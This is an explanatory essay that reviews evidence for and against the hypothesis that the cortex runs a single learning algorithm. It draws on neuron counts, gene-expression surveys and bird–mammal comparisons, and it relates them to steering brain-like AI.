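# Does the Cortex Run One Learning Algorithm? The Evidence and Its Bearing on Steering Brain-Like AI

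## What the hypothesis claims and which parts of the brain it concerns

Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every part of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, runs roughly the same learning algorithm. On this view, the cortex that handles vision differs from the cortex that handles speech because it has different inputs, connections and settings. The main rival is evolved modularity, the view that cortical areas have innate circuits that natural selection specialised for particular tasks.

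Neuroscientists have argued since the 1970s about whether the cortex runs one learning algorithm. AI researchers took up the question later, for two reasons. If one algorithm underlies most of human thought, researchers might find and copy it sooner than the brain's complexity suggests. And if that algorithm starts out knowing nothing, whatever makes people care about food, friends or fairness must come from outside it, which bears on how to give goals to a machine that learns the same way.

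### The anatomy

Most of the human cortex is neocortex, or isocortex. The neocortex is a thin sheet whose average thickness ranges from 0.4 to 2.8 millimetres across mammal species (Mahon, 2024, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*). Anatomists divide it into six layers by the size, shape and density of the neurons. Older parts of the cortex, called allocortex, have fewer layers. They include the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

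The layers differ in what they connect to. In sensory areas, layer 4 receives much of the input from outside the cortex. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 send output to other cortical areas and to layer 5. The neurons that send output outside the cortex, such as to the brainstem and spinal cord, are in layers 5 and 6. Most of these neurons are pyramidal cells, which excite the cells they contact and make up about 70 to 80 percent of neocortical neurons in placental mammals.

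In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann used small variations in the layering to divide the sheet into areas. A cortical area is a patch with its own connections and typical function, such as primary visual cortex (V1) or primary auditory cortex (A1). Mammals with small brains have perhaps 10 to 15 areas, by Mahon's account, and humans may have close to 200. A column is much smaller. It is a vertical group of neurons, about half a millimetre across, that runs through all the layers, and its neurons respond to similar stimuli.

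Signals from the senses mostly reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the middle of the brain. One part of it, the lateral geniculate nucleus, passes signals from the eyes to V1, and another, the medial geniculate nucleus, passes signals from the ears to A1.

Four other structures matter here. The striatum lies beneath the cortex, receives input from most of it, and helps the animal select actions and learn from reward. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, is best known for coordinating movement. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, but it also handles much of vision, hearing and movement independently.

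### From Mountcastle's columns to a single algorithm

In the mid-1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that receives signals from the skin and joints. When an electrode went straight down, nearly every neuron along its path responded to the same kind of stimulation at the same place on the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the place shifted gradually as the electrode advanced. Mountcastle inferred that the tissue consists of vertical columns. The idea met so much doubt that his co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper, according to *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016).

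In 1978 Mountcastle extended the idea to the whole neocortex. Anatomists had counted about 110 neurons in a standard narrow cylinder of cortex, whichever area they took it from, and studies of development suggested that the cortex grows as rows of such vertical units. Mountcastle argued that if the unit is the same everywhere, it probably processes its inputs in much the same way everywhere, and that an area becomes visual or motor through its connections. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory ...".

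The engineer Jeff Hawkins, inventor of the PalmPilot, brought this idea to a wide audience in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, where he called Mountcastle's paper the Rosetta stone of neuroscience. He also strengthened it, and the claim that one algorithm runs across the whole cortex should be credited to him rather than to Mountcastle. Mountcastle had written of a "qualitatively similar" processing function, and The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out that the phrase "common algorithm" is Hawkins's own. In his later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), Mountcastle allowed that modules may vary between large regions in their cell types, wiring and even mode of processing, and insisted on basic similarity only within a region.

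Later research has weakened the case for the column as the proposed unit. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, list three problems that remain after seven decades of work. Anatomists find no boundaries between columns. Many areas do not respond in a columnar way. Columns are also present in some animals and absent in others, with no visible effect. About 30 percent of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the columns that separate input from the two eyes in other monkeys. Mahon adds that later counts contradict the constant number of neurons that Mountcastle relied on.

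The uniformity hypothesis doesn't depend on columns, because cortical areas could still share a common circuit without them. The usual replacement for the column is the "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between excitatory and inhibitory cell types that has no fixed edges. *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* (2024), a study of primate cortex, gives the modern reasoning that nearly all areas share six layers with minor variations, so they may share one circuit, and understanding it would explain much about all of them. Researchers still disagree about what that circuit computes. Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning*, proposed that each column learns models of whole objects, but conceded that Mountcastle's hypothesis remains controversial partly because nobody has identified what a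 column does.

### Who is on which side

Some others who build computer models of the brain agree with Hawkins. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, endorses the idea that the cortex starts with no useful content, and Jacob Cannell argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that nearly all significant mental algorithms are learned. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and the psychologist Steven Pinker disagree, favouring innate, specialised modules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disagrees, objecting that the cortex has hundreds of anatomically distinct areas that probably differ in function too.

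These people are arguing about more than one claim. Marcus objects on the grounds of variety within the cortex. Cosmides and Tooby are concerned with how much of the mind is innate. A passage Cannell quotes from the literature on evolved modules lists face recognition and mate choice alongside heart rate regulation and sleep management. No supporter of uniformity thinks the cortex learns to regulate the heartbeat. The brainstem does that, so a theory of the cortex doesn't have to explain it.

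### Four claims that people run together

At least four separate claims travel under the name of "one learning algorithm":

1. *The same circuit.* Every cortical area contains the same kinds of cells in the same pattern of connections, with minor variations.
2. *The same learning rule.* Every area adjusts its connections in response to experience by the same procedure, though the speed of learning, the signals that drive it and the large-scale wiring may differ from place to place.
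3. *Learning from scratch.* The cortex, and perhaps other parts of the brain, starts with outputs useless to the animal and becomes useful only through learning within its lifetime.
4. *Hardwired steering.* Innate circuits elsewhere in the brain send the reward, error and attention signals that shape what the cortex learns to do.

Strictly, cortical uniformity is the claim that cortical areas share a learning rule. The usual evidence for it is that they have similar circuits, but similar circuits don't guarantee a shared rule. A wiring diagram records which cells connect to which, not how those connections change, so two areas with identical diagrams could change by different rules. The LessWrong essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* raises a related possibility by comparison with stem cells, which start out alike and become skin or muscle depending on where they are. Cortical areas might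 likewise carry several ready-made programs, with visual signals switching on one and sound another. Such a cortex would look uniform, and one area might even take over another's work, without any general learning algorithm. The essay considers this less plausible now that artificial neural networks have shown that one general method can learn very different tasks. That result makes a general algorithm more likely, but it is only weak evidence about which of the two evolution used.

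The same learning rule could also run on somewhat different circuits. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues this in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026). He grants that areas differ in number of layers, cell shape and wiring, but compares these differences to the settings of a single program. Part of his evidence is that six-layered neocortex changes gradually into the simpler allocortex. A program that sorts lists can't be turned into one that solves logic puzzles through small changes that each leave a working program, but part of a neural network can be shrunk bit by bit and the network will still learn at every stage. The gradual change in the cortex is suggestive, but here too anatomists observe the structure, and the continuity of the algorithm is inferred from it.

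Learning from scratch does not require uniformity. Byrnes points out that the cortex could run 50,000 very different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch, as long as each algorithm initially produced nothing useful. He doesn't believe the cortex is actually like this.

Whether uniformity requires learning from scratch is less clear. Byrnes thinks it more or less does, because adult areas do very different things, and if they all run one algorithm, the differences have to come from what each has learned. He says he cannot see how else it would work. But there is at least one coherent alternative, which he mentions elsewhere in the same piece and rejects. Some researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex resembles a neural network that arrives already trained. Every area could then share a learning rule but begin life with different,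 useful connection strengths specified by the genes. This leaves open whether a genome has room for so many specifications.

Steering is also a separate question from how much the cortex knows at birth. A brain with many innate rewards could also have an innate face-recognition module, and a cortex that learned only by predicting its next input could build a picture of the world with no reward at all. Adam Marblestone, who wrote Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions (measures of error that a learner tries to reduce), each of which might train a different part of the cortex. Such a brain would depend heavily on its genes but have almost no inborn knowledge in the cortex.

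The table sets out what one should find if each claim is true, and what would tell against it.

| Claim | What one should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The same circuit | The same cell types and connection patterns in sensory, motor and frontal areas, differing in degree | Cell types or connections that exist in only some areas and that those areas need for their work |
| The same learning rule | Cortex that receives unusual input early in life learns to process it much as the usual area would | Areas whose connections change by different rules, or that cannot learn from input that other areas handle easily |
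| Learning from scratch | Useful behaviour at birth comes from the brainstem and hypothalamus, and the cortex contributes only after it has had something to learn from | A cortical circuit that produces useful behaviour before any chance to learn, in the womb or after |
| Hardwired steering | Innate circuits outside the cortex whose signals change what an animal learns to seek or avoid | Animals that acquire the same aims when experimenters remove or alter those signals |

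Stable, specialised areas in the adult brain are not strong evidence against a single cortical learning algorithm, and neither is a genetic map of those areas. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) describes Brodmann's area 4 as the one final pathway for all voluntary movement. It still accepts, with qualifications, both that the mind is modular and that a single algorithm runs through most of the cortex, since a general learner can end up with specialised parts. Mahon reports that a growing number of researchers believe genes lay out the map of areas before birth, but a uniform learner would also need a genetic map of where its inputs go.

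The claim about the learning rule is weakest where it allows for different settings, because a broad enough allowance would make the claim impossible to refute. For instance, *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization* (2026) describes inhibitory cells in primate prefrontal cortex that fire in bursts, a pattern the study did not find in the visual cortex. This could be interpreted as a different circuit or as a different setting. Byrnes offers a more practical standard, that a researcher who really understood how one area of neocortex works would be well on the way to understanding all the others. This is probably the version that matters for anyone trying to copy the brain, but nobody can test it until somebody understands an area that well.

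### Neither a blank slate nor mere plasticity

Learning from scratch is a narrower idea than the old doctrine that the newborn mind is a blank slate. Byrnes compares the cortex to an artificial neural network whose connection strengths start at random. The network's first outputs are garbage, though its designers have already decided a great deal about it. In the brain, the genes would supply the rules by which connections change, the rules for turning input into output at any moment, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age. They would not supply content that is useful from the first day.

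Learning from scratch is also compatible with plenty of innate behaviour, which can come from brain parts that don't learn from scratch or from the learning itself. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can innately recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. A learning circuit that began with random noises could find the song by trial and error, and every bird of the species would arrive at the same tune. Most people would rightly call that song innate.

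"Plasticity" is too broad a term, because it covers any lasting change in the brain under certain conditions, including changes in fixed circuits. Male mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive because of a change in the hypothalamus that works rather like a counter. Rats that repeatedly run short of salt develop a stronger appetite for it. In both cases, genes have determined what the change will do, and experience adjusts perhaps a single quantity. A learning algorithm in Byrnes's sense adjusts thousands or millions of quantities, and nobody could list in advance what they will come to represent. He accepts that there is a grey area in principle, but says the real examples he has met fall clearly on one side or the other.

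### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the whole brain by this criterion. His learning subsystem consists of the parts he thinks learn from scratch, chiefly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about 10 percent more. His steering subsystem consists of the parts he thinks the genes specify, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It runs reflexes and bodily functions by itself and sends steering signals to the learning subsystem. Many of these signals come from innate drives, which are hardwired rules that make some events rewarding or aversive. On this account, a squirrel and a person may have similar learning algorithms and still live very differently, because only the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts.

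The division would explain why the brain processes each sense twice. Vision, for example, goes to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus in the brainstem. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes argues that this duplication serves a purpose. A mouse needs to flee from a dark shape expanding overhead the first time it sees one. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the neurons that come to represent such a shape will differ from mouse to mouse, so evolution cannot attach an escape reflex to them in advance. The reflex needs a separate detector with fixed wiring. The cortex can learn patterns too specific for evolution to have anticipated, such as the smell of a particular tree.

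This resembles the "triune brain", a discredited 1960s theory in which a reptilian core acquired newer layers on top, but Byrnes rejects that history. The earliest vertebrates already had a pallium, the part of the forebrain that becomes the cortex in mammals, and he thinks it was learning under the direction of a simpler brainstem and hypothalamus.

His interest is practical. Both pieces belong to *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series on how people could safely use brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to those of the human brain. Such a machine would need some steering signals to learn at all, but they would not have to be human ones. For example, a developer could pair a learner modelled on the cortex with a drive to raise a company's bank balance.

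## Surveys of cell types and wiring across the cortex

The claim that every cortical area contains the same circuit is the easiest part of the uniformity debate to check directly, because anatomists can count the cells in different areas, identify which genes those cells use and trace where their axons go. About fifty years of this work supports a looser kind of sameness than the one Mountcastle had in mind.

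### Counting neurons

Mountcastle's figure of about 110 neurons came from *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, by Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980) at Oxford. They cut brain tissue into slices 25 micrometres thick and counted the neurons in a strip of each slice, 30 micrometres wide, running from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter. They sampled six sites in each brain and two or three brains per species. The table gives their average counts per strip.

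| Species | Motor | Somatosensory (touch) | Frontal | Temporal | Parietal | V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 109 | 112 | 111 | 111 | 105 | 112 |
| Rat | 108 | 107 | 104 | 108 | 105 | 108 |
| Cat | 104 | 107 | 108 | 114 | 111 | 110 |
| Macaque | 110 | 109 | 112 | 110 | 115 | 268 |
| Human | 102 | 104 | 103 | 108 | 104 | 259 |

The one clear exception is V1 in primates, which has about 2.5 times as many neurons per strip as other areas. The researchers counted only about 170 neurons per strip in one macaque's V1, but later found that those slices had been cut 15 micrometres thick instead of 25, which accounts for the difference.

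The motor cortex is almost three times thicker in humans than in mice. Rockel and colleagues thought the extra thickness came mostly from longer and more branched connections, since the number of cells stayed the same. They also noted that in most areas, axons bound for the same kind of destination start in the same layers. They attributed most of the visible differences between areas to the size of the pathways entering and leaving them. From this they cautiously suggested that processing "might be essentially similar in all areas".

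People argued about the counts for thirty years before anyone repeated them directly with modern methods. Carlo and Stevens (2013) did so in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, using stereology, a set of sampling rules for estimating the number of objects in a volume from thin slices. They confirmed the original result and also found that the number of glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, rises with the thickness of the cortex.

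Other researchers had meanwhile reached the opposite conclusion. They flattened the whole cortical sheet of a monkey, cut it into pieces, dissolved each piece into loose cell nuclei and counted the nuclei that belonged to neurons. Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012) reanalysed these data in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*. They found that both the density of neurons and the number under each unit of surface rose steadily from the front of the cortex to the back, by about fivefold. Thickness varied only about twofold, because neurons were also packed more tightly in the regions that had more of them. The gradient probably arises because some frontal regions stop producing neurons earlier than regions at the back, by as much as three weeks in macaques.

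The results differ partly because the studies sampled different places. Rockel and colleagues had one site in frontal cortex, and they treated V1, at the high end of the slope, as a special case. V1 accounts for a factor of about 2.5 in the fivefold range. Carlo and Stevens repeated the same experiments, which confirmed the counts but did not test whether the sites were typical. The dissolving method covers the whole cortical sheet, with 141 samples in the baboon, but it destroys the layers and may miss some nuclei. Cahalane and colleagues argue that any loss would affect all samples about equally, which would leave the slope intact.

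Cahalane and colleagues have less evidence on the disputed point than it seems, though. Rockel and colleagues claimed that the number of neurons under a patch of surface was constant, not that density was. Cahalane and colleagues found the slope in density in seven primate species, four of which they examined themselves under a microscope, but they had data on the number of neurons under a patch from only one galago (a small primate) and one baboon.

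*The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports that the number of neurons under a unit of surface varies across the human cortex, and divides the grey matter into two quantitatively different zones. In mice, *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* reports that the number of neurons in a cortical region is closely related to the region's volume, but much less closely to its surface area. The visual areas differ from the rest.

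The claim that the number of neurons under a given area of cortex is constant across species has held up less well. The old figure of 110 neurons per strip comes to roughly 99,000 under each square millimetre, after correcting for the 18 percent shrinkage that Rockel and colleagues measured in a human brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives averages of about 123,000 for the squirrel monkey, 80,000 for humans and only 10,800 for the elephant. The old figure is tolerable for primates, but no adjustment for method is likely to make it fit elephants.

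Settling this dispute would not show whether the cortex has a single learning rule. A cortex with unequal numbers of neurons could still have one, since an artificial neural network can train wide and narrow layers by the same procedure, and equal numbers wouldn't have proved that it does. Cahalane and colleagues think the front-to-back difference in neuron numbers affects what each area computes. They suggest that because areas towards the front have fewer neurons per patch, information has to take a more compressed form as it moves forward from the sensory areas. They compare the cortex to a staircase, in which position matters but every step belongs to the same structure. This conjecture is compatible with uniformity if the differences between steps count as settings of a shared design.

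### Reading genes cell by cell

Checking whether different areas contain the same kinds of neuron is a stronger test than counting neurons, which treats them all as interchangeable. Researchers can now do this by measuring which genes each cell is using.

One group used BARseq to measure the expression of 104 genes, chosen to distinguish cell types, in 10.3 million cells from nine mouse forebrain hemispheres. About 4.2 million of these cells were cortical neurons. BARseq works on slices of tissue, so the group also knew where each cell lay.

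They sorted the cells at three levels of detail. The coarsest level separates excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and everything else. At the middle level, the excitatory neurons of the cortex fall into nine broad types, which differ in the layer they occupy and where they send their axons. Most cortical areas share all nine. One further broad type is specific to the medial cortex, on the inner face of the hemisphere.

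The areas began to differ at the finest level. A typical fine type turned up in six to twelve areas, and none was confined to a single area, but the proportions varied between areas and often changed abruptly near the borders anatomists had already drawn. The researchers could identify which area a small block of cortex came from 69 percent of the time using only its proportions of fine types, compared with 8 percent when they shuffled the data. They reached 75 percent using gene activity directly.

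Areas with similar mixes of cell types also formed modules. The visual and auditory areas made up one module, and the somatosensory and motor areas another. These modules largely matched the ones that earlier researchers had found by tracing connections, so areas that are heavily wired together tend to have similar cells. The survey can't establish whether the cells determine the wiring or the reverse.

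To test how much of the pattern depends on sensory input, the same researchers then removed both eyes from four mice one day after birth and compared their brains at four weeks with those of four littermates. No new fine type appeared, and none became much rarer or more common across the whole brain. Within V1, however, 16 fine types changed in frequency. A classifier usually distinguished blocks of V1 in blinded mice from those in sighted mice, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

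In the blinded mice, V1 became more like the visual areas on either side of it, and two of those areas became more like their own neighbours further out. All three shifted towards areas within the visual and auditory module. V1 was still easy to recognise, however. When the researchers matched blocks to areas in normal brains, V1 scored 0.98 in blinded mice and 0.97 in sighted ones.

A blinded mouse therefore still has a distinct V1. Signals from the eyes sharpen V1's identity, but most of that identity doesn't depend on them after birth. When an earlier group used genetic methods to remove the axons that run from the thalamus to the cortex in mice, the distinction between V1 and the neighbouring visual areas disappeared. The physical arrival of the axons seems to matter more for setting up V1 than the visual signals they later carry.

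A related experiment shows that visual experience most affects the excitatory cells in the upper layers of mouse V1. Cheng, Butrus and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-dependent specification of cell types and function in the developing cortex*, followed V1 cell types from 8 to 38 days after birth. The inhibitory types and the excitatory types in the deeper layers were present before the eyes opened, which happens at about two weeks. In layers 2 and 3, two excitatory types became three after the eyes opened. In mice kept in the dark from three weeks of age, the cells in these upper layers no longer fell into the three normal types, while the deeper layers kept theirs.

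Researchers define cell types by gene activity, which in the upper layers depends partly on what an animal has seen. Some of the difference between two adult areas may therefore come from their different inputs, and a uniform cortex would produce such differences too. The eye-removal experiment limits this explanation, since the mix of cell types in V1 stayed so distinctive without any sight.

### Human areas before birth

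Human fetal tissue shows the cortex before it has had any visual experience. Chemical gradients mark out rough regions early in development. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* (Bhaduri, Sandoval-Espinosa and colleagues, 2021) examined how these smooth gradients give rise to dozens of separate areas, which was poorly understood at the time.

In 2025, *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* mapped gene activity in more than 18 million cells of fetal cortex, from eight areas at seven ages. Across most of the cortex, the cells changed gradually from front to back. The exception was the border between V1 and the neighbouring area V2, where the neuron types already changed abruptly by week 20 of pregnancy. The University of Pennsylvania group that worked on the atlas points out that this is long before the border becomes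 visible in the anatomy. The six layers could also be detected from the types of excitatory neuron alone, about three months before they become visible under a microscope.

Visual experience cannot explain V1's sharp border in a fetus at week 20. The border is therefore evidence against the view that the early cortex is undifferentiated until sensory input divides it into areas. It is weaker evidence against a shared learning algorithm, because genes might mark out V1 only so that the right inputs reach it. Its sharpness does suggest that genes prepare V1 in more detail than other areas.

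Another large human atlas, *Molecular and cellular dynamics of the developing human neocortex* (2025), uses 38 samples that range from the first trimester to adolescence. It covers the prefrontal cortex and V1, which lie near opposite ends of the cortical sheet. Comparing two such distant areas is a good way to find large differences, but it can't show whether the cortex between them changes abruptly or gradually.

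### Areas that break the pattern

Primate V1 stands out in almost every survey. It has more neurons, a border that appears earlier and, by some counts, more than six layers. The number of layers depends partly on how they are labelled. Brodmann divided layer 4 of primate V1 into three parts, while another scheme, from 1967, gave it a single layer 4 and assigned the other subdivisions to layer 3. The extra neurons are harder to dismiss. Rockel and colleagues noticed that in the tree shrew, the part of V1 that receives signals from one eye has the usual 110 neurons per strip, while the part that receives them from both eyes has about 193. They wondered whether combining the two eyes' signals takes more cells, but left the question open.

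The motor cortex differs in the other direction, with a layer 4 so thin that anatomists long described it as missing. This fits poorly with Rockel and colleagues' account of why areas look different. They held that layer 4 is the main target of an area's strongest input, yet the motor cortex receives a strong input from the thalamus. They instead described large pyramidal cells as the motor cortex's dominant feature, and related them to the long axons it sends to other parts of the nervous system.

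Individual cells also vary between areas. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reviews work on pyramidal cells in layer 3 of the cortex in macaques and marmosets. In the primary visual cortex (V1), these cells have small dendrites (the branches that receive input) with few branches and few spines, the tiny bumps where most excitatory connections form. All three measures rise in V2 and again in visual areas further forward. A cell with more spines can combine more inputs, so two cells of the same broad type may function rather differently. The review concludes that recent research does not support the idea that the cortex repeats a standard minicolumn, a narrow vertical unit with a fixed set of cells and connections.

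The biggest anatomical contrast within the cortex, though, is between neocortex and allocortex, which can have as few as three layers. Rockel and colleagues' preliminary counts in the hippocampus and the piriform cortex, which handles smell, differed from those in the neocortex and from each other. Neocortex and allocortex are therefore good candidates for parts of the cortex that run unrelated algorithms, if any do.

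Byrnes takes the gradual change between allocortex and neocortex as a sign that the two don't work in fundamentally different ways. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he points to the strips between them, called periallocortex and proisocortex, which have intermediate structures. He also notes that the ancestors of mammals are thought to have had only allocortex. If that simpler sheet already ran a learning algorithm, evolution could have enlarged parts of it into the six-layered neocortex while keeping it working throughout.

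The argument makes an abrupt switch between two designs less plausible, but a gradual change could also come from two different circuits sharing the same strip of tissue. One could dwindle as the other grows, with each still working in its own way. A survey of structure would show a smooth transition whether the strip contained one circuit or two. To tell these apart, someone would have to show that an intermediate strip learns as a single circuit. The sharp border between V1 and V2, however, does not refute Byrnes, since a setting can change abruptly while the algorithm stays the same.

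### From shared parts to a shared algorithm

The mouse survey found no fine cell type confined to one area, and only one broad excitatory type confined to one region. This makes the most literal version of evolved modularity less likely, because if evolution had built a separate device for each mental task, one might expect at least some areas to have their own cell types. The areas share types in varying proportions, which is also what one would expect if they were versions of one design with adjustable settings.

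But evolved modularity doesn't require special cells, because the specialisation could lie in the connections. Chips that do very different jobs contain the same few kinds of transistor. The nine broad cell types could likewise support several innate circuits, or several learning rules, depending on how the cells connect and what changes those connections.

The choice of genes also limits the evidence. The BARseq researchers picked their 104 genes to tell cell types apart, and a gene can do that without playing any role in learning. Two areas could match on all 104 genes and still strengthen their connections under different conditions.

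Differences between fine types are just as hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues found that about 200 genes vary gradually across the excitatory cells of layers 2 and 3, including genes that regulate how synapses form. The cells need one of these genes, *Igsf9b*, to develop normal responses to signals from both eyes. So the mix of fine types in an area probably affects how its connections develop. Areas with different mixes might use different learning rules, or the same rule at different speeds, and researchers can't tell which from a census of cells. To find out, they would have to watch connections change in several areas under matched conditions, or give one area the input that normally goes to another, as researchers have done by rerouting visual signals into the auditory pathway of newborn ferrets.

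## Comparisons between mammals, birds, reptiles and insects

All mammals inherited a six-layered neocortex, so studying only mammals can't show whether flexible intelligence needs one. Birds never had a neocortex, and their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Comparing the two groups helps answer that question, and also helps show whether evolution made animals cleverer by enlarging one old brain design or by adding new ones.

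Birds lack the six layers of the mammalian neocortex. Yet according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, ravens plan for the future, crows count and use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. Another study gives its main result in its title, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Flexible behaviour therefore doesn't require the six layers, but birds might still have the circuit of the neocortex in a different arrangement.

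### The bird pallium

The bird pallium consists mostly of dense clusters of neurons. Its largest part is the dorsal ventricular ridge, or DVR, which grows from the lower and side parts of the embryo's pallium. The hyperpallium lies above the DVR and grows from the upper part of the embryo's pallium, as most of the mammalian neocortex does. Lizards and turtles also have a DVR, along with a thin, layered dorsal cortex.

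Anatomists once took the clusters as a sign that birds act mostly by reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in the DVR and found a circuit like the one in the neocortex. One group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus (roughly the job of layer 4 in the neocortex), a second combines them (roughly layers 2 and 3), and a third sends the result out of the pallium (roughly layers 5 and 6). Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium. He concluded that they had evolved separately.

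Stacho and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, strengthened the evidence for the resemblance that Karten had noticed. They used polarised light to map the direction of individual nerve fibres, and also traced local connections. According to Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, this work showed that the sensory parts of the bird pallium have layers and columns, with fibres crossing at right angles and the same small circuit repeated many times.

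This layout is missing from the nidopallium caudolaterale, the area that does most of what the prefrontal cortex does in mammals. When crows had to report whether they had seen a very faint stimulus, the activity of neurons there matched the crow's report, whether or not the stimulus had appeared. Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest that layers help with sensory input because it arrives as a map, such as the map of the visual field on the retina. Birds seem to do some of their most flexible processing in tissue that doesn't look like cortex. The bird pallium is also less uniform than the neocortex, which fits poorly with the idea that general learning requires one repeated circuit.

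### Similar circuits from different cells

In February 2025, *Science* published two studies that compared how these circuits develop. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) studied chicks, geckos and mice. (Amniotes include mammals, birds and reptiles.) At early, middle and late stages of neuron production, they injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. They later looked for the labelled neurons to see when each part of the circuit had formed.

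| Circuit | Order in which its neurons form |
|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Output neurons first, then those that receive thalamic signals, then those in layers 2 and 3 that combine them |
| Chick DVR | Receiving neurons first; many of the last neurons to form never join the circuit |
| Chick hyperpallium | No fixed order; all three kinds form together, mostly in the middle and late stages |
| Gecko DVR | Receiving neurons first |
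| Gecko dorsal cortex | Output neurons first |

Most of the chick measurements come from five to nine animals each. The gecko results come from eight embryos, too few for statistical tests, so the apparent match between the gecko's dorsal cortex and the mouse's neocortex is tentative.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also measured gene activity in neurons that had formed early, about 3,100 from chicks and 3,600 from mice. They pooled the cells from both species and grouped them by similarity. The inhibitory neurons fell into four groups that each contained cells from both species. The excitatory neurons fell into six groups, and in four of these more than 85 percent of the cells came from one species. A single progenitor cell in a mouse can produce every kind of excitatory neuron in the cortical circuit, but a chick needs at least two kinds of progenitor, in different places, to build the circuit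 in the DVR.

Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cells from the whole chicken pallium with cells from mice and reptiles. They too found that most inhibitory types match across the groups. Excitatory types match in the region of the hippocampus but have mostly diverged elsewhere. The preprint reports data from about 92,000 cells from adult chickens and 142,000 from embryos at eight stages. It also reports that the DVR neurons that receive thalamic signals, which do the job of layer 4, have gene activity most like that of cells in the mouse's smell cortex.

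In the chicken atlas, however, neurons in the hyperpallium and in the nidopallium, the main part of the DVR, come from separate lineages and look different for most of their time in the egg, but by adulthood several types are almost indistinguishable between the two regions. Zaremba and colleagues propose that the increase in sensory input after hatching completes this convergence, though they haven't tested the idea by depriving chicks of input. If they are right, two regions with different origins become alike because they do similar work, which roughly fits the case for uniformity. The convergence also means that neurons from different places in the embryo can end up as the same type.

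### Whether the circuit is inherited

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals evolved their sensory circuits separately. Their argument depends on the premise that an inherited circuit must still develop in the same way. They support this premise with evidence from the cerebellum, whose circuit forms in the same order across the amniotes they had studied. They also point out that nobody has found the three-station circuit in amphibians, and that researchers failed to confirm an early report of it in bony fish.

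This premise may not hold, because natural selection acts on what a circuit does and so could preserve the finished circuit while the steps that build it drift. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues mention this possibility and accept that their methods can't rule out common descent, but consider separate origins the simpler explanation.

Some evidence does suggest shared ancestry. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* (Suzuki and Hirata, 2014) describes chicken neurons that use counterparts of the genes that mark particular layers of the mammalian neocortex. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also found some of these genes in chick neurons, but never in the combination that defines a mammalian cell type. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), a third paper in the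 same issue of *Science*, compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type. In this comparison, neurons in the mesopallium, a part of the DVR that combines signals, most resembled neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex. But those layers mainly send signals out, so the mesopallium's closest genetic match is not the part of the neocortex most similar to it in function.

Specialists disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. When Quanta Magazine asked three of them, Maria Tosches chose Puelles, Onur Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's ideas, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led the chick, gecko and mouse study, said both were right. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* still describes the competing models as unresolved, and stresses how much cell populations have in common despite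 their different layouts. Separate origins now look more likely than not for most of the excitatory cells, but are less certain for the whole circuit.

If the circuits did evolve separately, evolution reached a similar solution at least twice with different cells. That suggests a good general learning algorithm can run on different types of cells, and that someone copying it might not need to reproduce every type. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four other features that birds and mammals seem to have evolved independently: large numbers of neurons in areas that combine information, an area like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to such areas, and similar activity during working memory.

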